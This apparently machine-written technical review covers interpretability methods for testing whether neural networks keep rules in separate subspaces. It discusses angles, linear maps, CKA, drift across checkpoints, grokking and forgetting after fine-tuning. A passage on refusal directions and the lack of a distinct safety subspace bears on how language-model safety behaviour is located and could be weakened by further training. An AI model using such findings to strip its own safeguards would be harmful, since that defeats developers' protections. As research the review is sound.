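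They found a similar pattern in 11 of 12 pretrained language models. Prompts for familiar word tasks, such as translating into French, had a projection R² of 0.51 to 0.67 on the subspace of those tasks. Odd variants, such as spelling the answer backwards, had an R² of at most 0.12. In the exception, Gemma-3-4B, the variants reached 0.41, but ordinary prose with no task reached 0.38, so most of that overlap came from a direction common to all inputs. They did not delete subspaces in these models, so this evidence is only geometric.

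### Rules that a rotation cannot separate

Two rules may also be separable when their subspaces are not at right angles. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) compares three ways of dividing a layer's activity between two tasks. The strictest assigns whole neurons to each task. A looser one rotates the layer first, and the loosest instead applies an invertible linear map, with a limit on how much more it can stretch some directions than others.

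They trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 11 tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. For these two tasks, they fitted a map Q so that one group of the coordinates Qh was sufficient for the first task and another group for the second. On held-out trials, they set one group to zero at every time step, converted the result back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue.

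They summarised the damage in a double dissociation index:

index = max(0, smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop)

Suppose deleting A lowers accuracy by 0.60 on task A and 0.10 on task B, while deleting B lowers it by 0.50 on task B and 0.05 on task A. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. It is positive only if both intended drops are larger than both unintended ones.

The result depended on the activation function:

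| Division of the layer | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of the neurons varied mainly during one of the two tasks, compared with 30 per cent in the tanh networks. A researcher who examined only single neurons would have concluded that the tanh networks do not separate the tasks. Even searching for the best assignment of neurons raised the index only to 0.08.

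Another set of tanh networks received noisy motion and colour signals together and had to report whichever a cue selected. Here even rotations left the index near zero for subspaces of 2 to 50 dimensions. A general linear map with 15 dimensions per task gave an index of 0.28. Deleting the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion by about 39 per cent and on colour by less than 4 per cent, and deleting the colour subspace had the reverse effect.

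A linear map can succeed where a rotation fails. Suppose rule A lies along a = (1, 0) and rule B along b = (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees away. The activation 2a + 3b is about (4.12, 2.12). Ordinary deletion of A sets the first coordinate to zero, which removes 4.12 units along a. Only 2 of these belong to rule A, and the other 2.12 come from rule B. If a later layer reads rule B along b, it receives only half of B's signal. A linear map can instead recover the coefficients 2 and 3 and subtract 2a, leaving 3b.

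Separating the two amounts becomes less reliable as the angle θ shrinks, because it magnifies noise by a factor of up to 1/sin θ. This factor is 1.4 at 45 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees.

Such a flexible map might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested this on the motion and colour networks, where the fitted maps had an average index of 0.26. Random maps that stretched space by the same amounts averaged 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled labels averaged 0.010. The method also failed to separate tasks that share a computation. When both tasks required comparing two stimuli and one added a delay, the index never exceeded about 0.05. These controls make it unlikely that the map's flexibility alone explains the result.

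The same networks also show that orthogonal directions can be irrelevant to behaviour. Linear regression identified one direction that predicted motion with an R² of 0.77 and another that predicted colour with an R² of 0.76. The two were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of −0.03, but deleting either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent, so the network did not need that single direction for the task.

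They also applied the method to pretrained models, separating content from style in image networks and syntax from meaning in language models. A general linear map usually gave the best separation and assigning whole neurons the worst. They measured success by whether each subspace retrieved similar images or sentences, but did not test how a deletion affects the model's behaviour.

### What angles reveal in other networks

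*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* directly tests whether the angle between subspaces matters in vision networks. Pretraining on photographs increased the smallest angle between the subspaces for number and proportion in all 12 architectures. The researchers then edited the pretrained networks' activations to change this angle by up to 15 degrees in either direction, while keeping the spread of responses to each dot pattern nearly the same.

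After each edit, they fitted new linear decoders for both quantities, deleted one quantity's subspace and measured how much the other decoder's error increased. A larger angle between the subspaces reduced this increase but hardly changed decoding accuracy before the deletion. High decoding accuracy for two rules is therefore not evidence that the rules occupy separate subspaces.

The geometry makes an effect of this size plausible. If a decoder reads a signal along the signal's own direction, deleting another direction at an angle θ to it leaves a fraction sin²θ of the signal, which is 75 per cent at 60 degrees and 93 per cent at 75 degrees.

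However, the angle didn't predict all the differences between trained and untrained networks. In AlexNet, deleting the proportion subspace increased the average error in number by 3.22 dots before pretraining and 1.97 after. Deleting the number subspace increased the error in proportion by 0.26 steps before pretraining and 0.34 after, even though the angle had grown. These errors come from decoders the researchers had already fitted, and a decoder trained after the deletion might recover some of the lost information.

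Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, followed how five subspaces separated during training. They combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes into a single token at each step, so nothing in the input showed that a token had parts. Tracking the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately would take 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variance.

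Each process's subspace was found by varying only that process's outputs and applying PCA to the resulting activations. The overlap between the leading two-dimensional subspaces fell during training for all ten pairs of processes. The five subspaces needed 14 dimensions when counted separately but filled only 12 together, so some of them still shared directions.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate tracking less accurate than joint tracking. The networks still compressed their activity to about ten dimensions early in training. With enough noise, this activity later spread into more dimensions. This suggests that transformers tend to separate independent processes even when doing so makes predictions somewhat less accurate. The main experiments did not delete the subspaces, so they do not show whether a later layer can lose one process without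 affecting the others.

A high overlap also needs a behavioural test. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the subspaces that Llama uses for the same variable in different tasks, such as months and ordinary addition, overlapped most around layer 18. The average cosine was well above the value of about 0.05 expected for random 16-dimensional subspaces in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. This baseline is probably too low, because the search for each subspace started within the principal components that held at least 90 per cent of the variance.

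Swapping activations between tasks showed that the tasks use a common code for sums. Deletion alone could not have shown this, because it would also harm both tasks if two different rules happened to use the same directions. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the second month, because 14 is two more than 12. These swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Copying activity from questions about months into addition prompts revealed the intermediate sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

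Some comparisons of rules use the weights instead of the activations. *Learning to Disentangle Latent Reasoning Rules with Language VAEs* (Zhang, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) studied whether autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct text, separate reasoning rules in their parameters. The cosine between two rules' gradients shows whether a small training step for one rule would help or harm the other. It doesn't measure the angle between the rules' subspaces in a layer's activations, and the two can differ.

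### Orthogonality depends on the inner product

All the angles so far use the ordinary dot product, which weights every neuron equally and treats the neurons' axes as perpendicular. Other inner products can be defined with a symmetric matrix M that has positive eigenvalues. Two vectors u and v are orthogonal under M if uᵀMv = 0.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that a language model's outputs give no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product over other inner products. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product λ·γ, where λ is the model's final activation vector and γ is the token's vector. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves all the scores the same but can change the angles between the γ vectors. Cain demonstrated the same freedom to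 transform the vectors between layers.

Their alternative is an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are orthogonal. In practice, they set M to the inverse covariance matrix of the token vectors.

For example, suppose this covariance matrix is two-dimensional, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then M is the matrix with rows (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1), divided by 0.36. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at 90 degrees under the ordinary dot product, but their cosine under M is −0.8, so the lines they span are 37 degrees apart. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 1) are 51 degrees apart under the ordinary dot product but orthogonal under M.

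The ordinary dot product still matters in practice when researchers delete one subspace with an ordinary projection, because it determines how much of the other subspace they remove. But a claim that the network itself keeps two rules orthogonal should not depend entirely on using the dot product. Researchers can repeat the calculation under another inner product, xᵀMy, by multiplying all the vectors by the square root of M before finding the principal angles. They also need to recompute the chance level under that inner product.

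### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Even if two directions are orthogonal in one layer, deleting one can change the other's signal later in the network. This can happen through normalisation, because many transformer layers divide their input by a measure of its overall length. Suppose rule A contributes 3 units along one axis, rule B contributes 1 unit along an orthogonal axis, and nothing else is active. The total length is √10, so rule B's signal is 0.32 after normalisation. If a researcher deletes rule A before normalisation, rule B's signal becomes 1, about three times as strong. The effect would be smaller with many other signals in the layer.

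In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-based search to find several directions, and cones of directions, that affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Earlier work had suggested that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that orthogonal directions were not necessarily independent under intervention.

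Representational independence is a stricter criterion than orthogonality. Two directions are representationally independent if deleting either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged throughout the network. Researchers have used this criterion to find refusal directions that are more nearly independent than orthogonality alone would guarantee. These directions all affect the same behaviour, so they don't demonstrate a double dissociation between rules. To demonstrate one for two different rules, a researcher would also need to test each behaviour after each deletion.

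Ponkshe and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, looked in both the weights and the activations of language models for a subspace that selectively controlled safety, and found none. Subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened unsafe behaviour, and prompts with different safety implications activated overlapping representations. Finding directions that control refusal is therefore not enough to show that safe behaviour as a whole has its own subspace.

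This is evidence against a simple defence in which developers protect a "safety subspace" while they continue to train the rest of the model, but it does not rule out every form of separation. In the motion and colour networks, a search limited to rotations found nothing, while a search over general linear maps found a double dissociation. Safety may also be too broad to count as one rule. It includes recognising harmful requests, deciding whether to refuse and wording the reply, and a network could keep some of these in separate subspaces while the rest overlap with its ordinary abilities.

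## Following a rule across checkpoints and layers

Two rules in the same layer and checkpoint share a coordinate system, so a researcher can measure the angle between them directly. To follow one rule across checkpoints or layers, the researcher first has to establish that a direction in one activation matrix means the same thing in another.

### When directions can be compared

| Comparison | Do the two share coordinates? | Before measuring angles |
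|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints of one training run | Yes | Check whether the whole layer has rotated |
| Two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint | Yes, at the start of fine-tuning | Make the same check |
| The residual stream at two layers of one transformer | Partly | Check whether the same signals are present in both |
| The internal neurons of two different layers | No | Fit a map between the layers, or use CCA or CKA instead |
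| Two networks with different starting weights | Hardly at all | Fit a rotation |

De Varda and colleagues found only a slight preference for the original axes across language models. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different seeds matched a little better than other pairs, with an average correlation of 0.30 between matched neurons. But a random rotation lowered this correlation by about as much as it did for unrelated models.

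They also followed this preference through 29 checkpoints of Pythia models in five sizes, comparing pairs of models that differed in seed and data order. Before training, the original axes beat a random rotation by only 0.003 on average, which was not statistically significant. By step 143,000 the gap was 0.014, and the largest increase came after about step 30,000. The shared axes therefore seem to be mostly learned. One possible cause is Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately.

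In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) show how much an alignment can recover. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to add two numbers modulo 97, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. They then passed one network's hidden activity to the output layer of another:

| Source of the hidden activity | Map between the networks | Accuracy |
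|---|---|---|
| Same task, different seed | None | 1.0% |
| Same task, different seed | Random rotation | 0.9% |
| Same task, different seed | Fitted rotation | 95.8% |
| Untrained network | Fitted rotation | 0.6% |
| Network trained on random labels | Fitted rotation | 0.7% |
| Network trained to multiply modulo 97 | Fitted rotation | 1.4% |

Guessing would give 1.0 per cent accuracy. The rotation was computed from training examples and the accuracy was measured on others. The last three rows show that a flexible fit alone doesn't produce the result.

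Linear CKA did not detect this equivalence, even though rotations don't affect it. It averaged 0.10 between trained networks, lower than the 0.14 between untrained ones. The trained networks represent numbers as combinations of waves around a circle of 97 positions. Each uses most of the 48 possible frequencies, but the strongest ones differ between seeds. This difference probably explains the low score, because CKA gives the most weight to the strongest patterns.

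### From one layer to the next

A signal in the residual stream keeps the same direction from one layer to the next unless a layer changes it, so angles between layers are well defined. But a large angle may mean either that the signal has changed direction or that a different signal has replaced it.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, measured such angles in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using sparse autoencoders that were each trained on one layer. Most of an autoencoder's features are active on few tokens (words or pieces of words), but some are active on many. For each layer, the researchers took the span of the features active on more than 20 per cent of tokens. They then computed the median principal angle between the spans for every pair of layers.

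The layers formed three groups. Layers 0 to 4 had similar subspaces, layers 10 to 22 shared a different one, and the subspaces of the last few layers were at large angles to those of all earlier layers. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent gave the same groups with less overlap.

The features' content also changed across layers. Many in the early layers tracked the position within a sentence or paragraph, some in the middle layers tracked the topic of a passage, and many in the last layer made next words with a particular first letter more likely. At least some of the large angles therefore reflect new signals rather than old signals that changed direction. Features that tracked the distance from the start of the text appeared throughout the model, but testing whether their direction stayed the same would require extracting it separately at each layer.

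Pairs of these features can also add noise to the principal angles. An autoencoder's feature activations cannot be negative, so it often uses two features with nearly opposite directions to cover a single line. An orthonormal basis of their span contains that line and a second direction made from the small part of the features that lies off it, which may be mostly noise. If every feature belonged to such a pair, up to half of the principal angles could reflect noise, and the median would fall on the boundary between the meaningful angles and the noisy ones. Dropping the smallest singular values of the matrix of feature directions would avoid this.

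The subspace itself doesn't seem to be an artefact of the autoencoder. When the researchers deleted it from layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder on what remained, the new autoencoder had almost no features that were active on many tokens. Deleting the span of an equal number of rarer features did not have this effect.

### A procedure for checkpoints

1. Run the same inputs through every checkpoint, with balanced examples of the rule. For a refusal direction, these could be a few hundred harmful and harmless requests. Leave out tokens with extreme activations. De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of each sentence because its activation was orders of magnitude larger in most models and inflated their scores.
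2. Extract the rule's subspace at every checkpoint with the same method and the same dimension k.
3. Compute the split-half ceiling. Using one half of the examples at the first checkpoint and the other half at the second keeps the errors independent, and the ceiling is then simply √(s₁s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the split-half agreements.
4. Compare each checkpoint with the previous one and with the final one.
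5. Train a probe at one checkpoint, freeze it, and test it at the others. Train a new probe at each checkpoint for comparison.

Both comparisons in step 4 are necessary because small changes can accumulate. The table shows three cases over 18 intervals between checkpoints:

| What happens at each interval | Cosine between neighbours | Cosine between first and last |
|---|---|---|
| No movement, but sampling error limits the cosine to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
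| A turn of 5 degrees, each time towards a new direction | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| A turn of 5 degrees, always in the same plane | 0.996 | 0 |

When a rule's direction settles, its cosine with the final checkpoint reaches the limit set by sampling error well before the end of training and stays there. A rising cosine alone is not evidence of settling, because the cosine would also rise toward the end if the direction kept wandering at a constant rate.

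The old probe tests whether a later component with fixed weights could still use the signal. Suppose two classes are four standard deviations apart along the rule's direction, with equal noise in every direction. A probe with its boundary halfway between them is right 98 per cent of the time. If the direction turns by an angle θ, the separation along the old probe is multiplied by cos θ. The old probe's accuracy falls to 84 per cent at 60 degrees and 50 per cent at 90 degrees, while a new probe would still reach 98 per cent. It is best to subtract each checkpoint's average activation first, because a shift of the whole layer could put both classes on the same side of the old boundary.

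An old probe can also fail when the signal hasn't moved. In the earlier example, if the two neurons stopped being correlated, the old probe's accuracy would fall from 80 to 65 per cent, while a new probe would reach 69. Researchers should therefore also check the mean difference, which would not change in this case.

If the old probe fails and the new one works, one can check whether the whole layer rotated, much as McCann did with a sparse autoencoder. One fits a rotation between the checkpoints on inputs unrelated to the rule, undoes it, and tries the old probe again. If the old probe works again, the rule moved with the rest of the layer.

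### Four outcomes

| | Information kept | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction kept** | The cosine is as high as sampling error allows, and both probes work | Both probes fail, but with enough examples the cosine is still high |
| **Direction turned** | The cosine is lower, the old probe weakens and the new one works | Both probes fail, and the cosine is low |

In the twelve-neuron layer's MOVED case, the direction turned but its information stayed intact. In the ERASED case, the information is gone and there is no direction left to compare, so the new estimates from the two split halves differ.

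A rule's direction can also stay the same after most of the information along it is lost. Suppose neuron 11 still carries the rule's signal, but the signal's variance has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, and added noise with a variance of 0.099 keeps the total at 0.1. If the signal is on for half the examples, even the best probe is right only about 54 per cent of the time. The true difference of class means still points along neuron 11, but a split-half agreement of 0.9 would require about 45,000 examples per class in each half. With 1,000, the agreement would be about 0.17, and the rule would look erased.

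Whole-layer scores are of limited help here because they would be almost the same for the faded signal (mean CCA 0.92, linear CKA 0.999) as for the erased one.

A new probe may decode the rule even if the network no longer applies it, so researchers also need to test the network's behaviour at each checkpoint and check whether deleting the subspace changes that behaviour.

### Rotation within a subspace

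Principal angles do not detect rotation within a subspace. If a rule occupies a plane and its two signals rotate by 90 degrees within that plane, both principal angles remain zero, even though a frozen probe for one signal would now read the other.

Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, explains how such rotation can continue after learning has finished. The simplest network in the study has n inputs and m outputs, y = Wx. It learns to represent the m input directions with the most variance and discard the rest, using the update

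ΔW = ηy(x − Wᵀy)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate. After learning, Wᵀy equals the relevant part of the input, x_rel, so the bracket contains only the irrelevant part, x_irr. The update becomes

ΔW = η(Wx_rel)x_irrᵀ

An input does not disturb the weights if it is entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant. Most inputs contain both parts, so they keep disturbing the weights. Further updates correct errors in the subspace the network represents, but they don't correct rotations of the outputs, because any rotation represents that subspace equally well. The rotation therefore accumulates.

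In simulations, the learned subspace and the lengths of the output vectors were stable, while the outputs for relevant inputs gradually lost their similarity to earlier ones. If every relevant direction has variance 1 and every irrelevant one has variance λ, the rate of rotation between two outputs is proportional to

η³(n − m)λ²/(1 − λ)

Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4 makes the rotation about five times as fast, and halving the learning rate makes it eight times slower. Three other networks, including an autoencoder and a network trained with labels, showed the same dependence on irrelevant inputs. The networks in the analysis are linear, so the formulas may not carry over to large language models.

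CCA and CKA between the early and late outputs would be 1. This drift could explain part of what Si and Qin observed in their image classifier. Researchers can detect rotation within a subspace by comparing the average activity for each condition, such as each month or number, at the two checkpoints.

### A subspace that settles after the behaviour appears

Grokking is a delayed kind of learning in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. Mehendale and Chopra followed it in 15 of their addition networks, using 35 per cent of all pairs of numbers for training. They applied singular value decomposition to the hidden layer's input weights, kept the 89 strongest of 128 directions, and computed the mean cosine of the principal angles with the final subspace at step 100,000. "Progress" in the table is the share of the distance from chance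 to perfect overlap in hidden space:

| Step | Accuracy on new pairs | Hidden space | Progress | Input space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 5% | 0.775 | 1% | 0.608 |
| 5,000 | Below 5% | 0.782 | 4% | 0.623 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.807 | 15% | 0.677 |
| 12,500 | 96% | 0.837 | 28% | 0.723 |
| 15,000 | 100% | 0.875 | 45% | 0.773 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0.925 | 67% | 0.843 |
| 30,000 | 100% | 0.961 | 83% | 0.910 |
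| 50,000 | 100% | 0.983 | 93% | 0.967 |
| Random subspaces | – | 0.773 | 0% | 0.606 |

The chance level in hidden space is high because any two 89-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space share at least 50 dimensions. When accuracy reached 96 per cent, the subspace had moved little more than a quarter of the way from chance to its final position. It kept moving for tens of thousands of steps after the network stopped making mistakes.

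However, these 89 directions are not a clearly defined rule subspace. Mehendale and Chopra chose 89 because it was the median number of directions the final networks needed to keep 99 per cent of their accuracy. The same criterion gave about 110 directions at step 12,500 and 65 at step 20,000. Much of this drop came from growth in the margin, the difference between the correct output and the best wrong one. As the margin grows, a network can lose more directions before its answers change. The networks needed between 122 and 127 directions throughout to keep the outputs themselves within 10 per cent of their original values.

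The late movement also seems to depend more on the optimiser than on the rule. By step 20,000 the gradients were so small that Adam's updates worked like ordinary gradient descent with a very large learning rate. In three networks, the researchers divided this effective rate by 100 from then on. At step 100,000 these networks still needed only 65 directions, instead of 89, and their accuracy was still 100 per cent.

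A transfer test gives a different picture of when the rule settled. The researchers passed the hidden activity from step 10,000 to the final output layer of the same network. This gave the right answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the network itself at step 10,000. The information that the early network could use was therefore already largely in a form that the final output layer could use, although the weight subspace was still close to chance. Fitting a rotation to align the activity before the transfer lowered the accuracy to 25 per cent. Alignment can lower accuracy when the coordinates already match, because the fit minimises the total difference in activity and gives no special weight to the answer.

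The timing was different in a one-layer transformer trained on the same task. All 29 networks that grokked had memorised their training data by step 250, but they reached 95 per cent accuracy on new pairs between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Keeping the outputs within 10 per cent required 27 to 53 directions per weight matrix 3,000 steps before a network reached that accuracy, 11 to 17 when it did, and 9 to 14 another 3,000 steps later. Most of the narrowing therefore happened as the behaviour appeared. These counts don't show whether the remaining directions changed afterwards.

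Limiting the rank of the weights from the start did not make the transformers learn the rule sooner. With the MLP's input matrix limited to 32 directions, they reached 95 per cent accuracy after about 14,350 steps on average, compared with 14,100 for a control with the same factorised weights but no limit. Tighter limits delayed learning or made it fail. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that the compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause.

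### Movement of weights and movement of activations

The grokking study measured weights, but in its addition networks the result also applies to activity. Each number switches on one of 97 input neurons, so the inputs vary almost equally in every direction. The main directions of the input weights therefore nearly match the principal components of the hidden layer before its activation function.

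In deeper networks the two can come apart. Suppose a layer receives activity X and computes H = XW. If further training changes these to X′ and W′, the change in the layer's activity is

H′ − H = (X′ − X)W′ + X(W′ − W)

The first term can change the layer's activity even if that layer's weights are frozen, because earlier layers have changed. The second term can be zero even if the weights have changed, as long as the inputs don't vary along the affected directions.

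In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an unfinished draft, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared weights before and after fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen models on a card game in which the player makes 24 from four cards, with the jack, queen and king each counting as 10. They used worked solutions first (supervised fine-tuning), then reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. When the face cards instead counted as 11, 12 and 13, Llama's accuracy peaked at 17.5 per cent early in supervised fine-tuning, fell to 9.0 per cent by the end of that stage, and recovered to 15.4 per cent after reinforcement learning.

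The singular values of the weight matrices hardly changed in either stage. The principal angles between the old and new singular vectors started at about 25 to 30 degrees and rose towards 90, and the curves for the two stages were almost identical. Jin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning mainly rotates the weights.

These angles are weak evidence that fine-tuning caused a rotation, because random subspaces would produce nearly the same curve for both stages. The plotted matrix is an MLP's up-projection, which in Llama maps 4,096 dimensions to 14,336. Two random 4,096-dimensional subspaces of a 14,336-dimensional space would have principal angles ranging from about 25 to about 90 degrees. On the input side, the full set of singular vectors spans all 4,096 dimensions, so every angle would be zero regardless of training.

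Jin and colleagues also put the original singular vectors back into the fine-tuned weights while keeping the new singular values. Restoring the top 20 per cent of the directions, or the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70 to 80 per cent of the performance on the changed rule. But the singular values had hardly changed, so restoring the vectors came close to restoring the original weights. The result shows that undoing much of the fine-tuning brings back the lost ability, which would happen even if the damage had nothing to do with rotation.

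They argue that training favours rotations because two consecutive matrices can rotate in opposite ways without changing their product. Cain demonstrated the same freedom between layers. This freedom makes such rotations harmless but doesn't cause the loss to favour them, so they would have to come from something else, such as the noise in Pashakhanloo's networks. The argument also fails across an MLP's activation function, which acts on each neuron separately.

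### Fine-tuned models and forgetting

Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint start with the same coordinates but can develop different subspaces. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, each to translate either from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, or from one of those languages into English. They took the strongest directions of each model's activity on the translated text and computed the median principal angle between models.

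Among the models that translate from English, these subspaces diverged substantially in the upper layers, although the models still used nearly the same neurons. In the middle and upper layers, the vectors recording how often each neuron was active typically had a cosine above 0.98 between different models.

On the translated text, the models diverged abruptly between layer 34 and layer 36, the last layer. A model's average linear CKA with the other three fell from between 0.73 and 0.93 to between 0.10 and 0.25. On the English text, it was still 0.95 to 0.97 in layer 36.

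The researchers tested whether this mattered by merging the four models' weights into one. When translating from English, the best merged model averaged 3.6 on BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. The separate models averaged 18.2. Replacing the merged model's last five layers with those of the model for the target language raised its score to 7.2, while replacing five random other layers raised it only to 4.2. The mismatch in the last layers therefore accounts for part of the loss in quality, but most of the loss remained after they were replaced.

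The same study offers some evidence on forgetting. For each source language, the table shows how similar the model trained on it is to the other three models in layer 36, and how well those three translate it into English:

| Source language | CKA, source text | CKA, English translation | BLEU of the other three models | BLEU before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.62 | 0.89 | 20.8 | 18.8 |
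| Bengali | 0.60 | 0.88 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| Telugu | 0.48 | 0.83 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Tamil | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.9 | 4.0 |

Lower CKA went with a larger loss of ability, but four languages are too few to establish a relationship, and the original model was already better at Hindi and Bengali. A model can fail almost completely to translate even when its CKA on the English text is 0.78, as the Tamil row shows.

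Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested more directly whether the size of an internal change predicts forgetting. They trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone, with many different settings and training methods, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained, using a fitted quadratic curve:

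| Change from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities on the digits (KL divergence) | 0.96 |
| Weights, by spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activations, by Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
| Activations, by sum of absolute differences | 0.52 |
| Weights, by sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In one task, any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4. If the original network gives "2" and "4" probabilities of 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, both networks are always right, but the KL divergence is 0.51. In language models, KL divergence on the new task explained less of the forgetting, with an R² of 0.71.

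The amount of forgetting differed between training methods even when the activations moved by the same amount. This would be expected if some of the movement were harmless, since a distance between activations also counts rotations that later layers can undo. The test did not include principal angles or an old probe for the clothing task, which could have separated movement of the old rule from movement elsewhere in the layer.

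Counting changed weights can mislead too. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning seemed to update only a small share of a model's weights because many updates were too small to register in the 16-bit format bfloat16. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.
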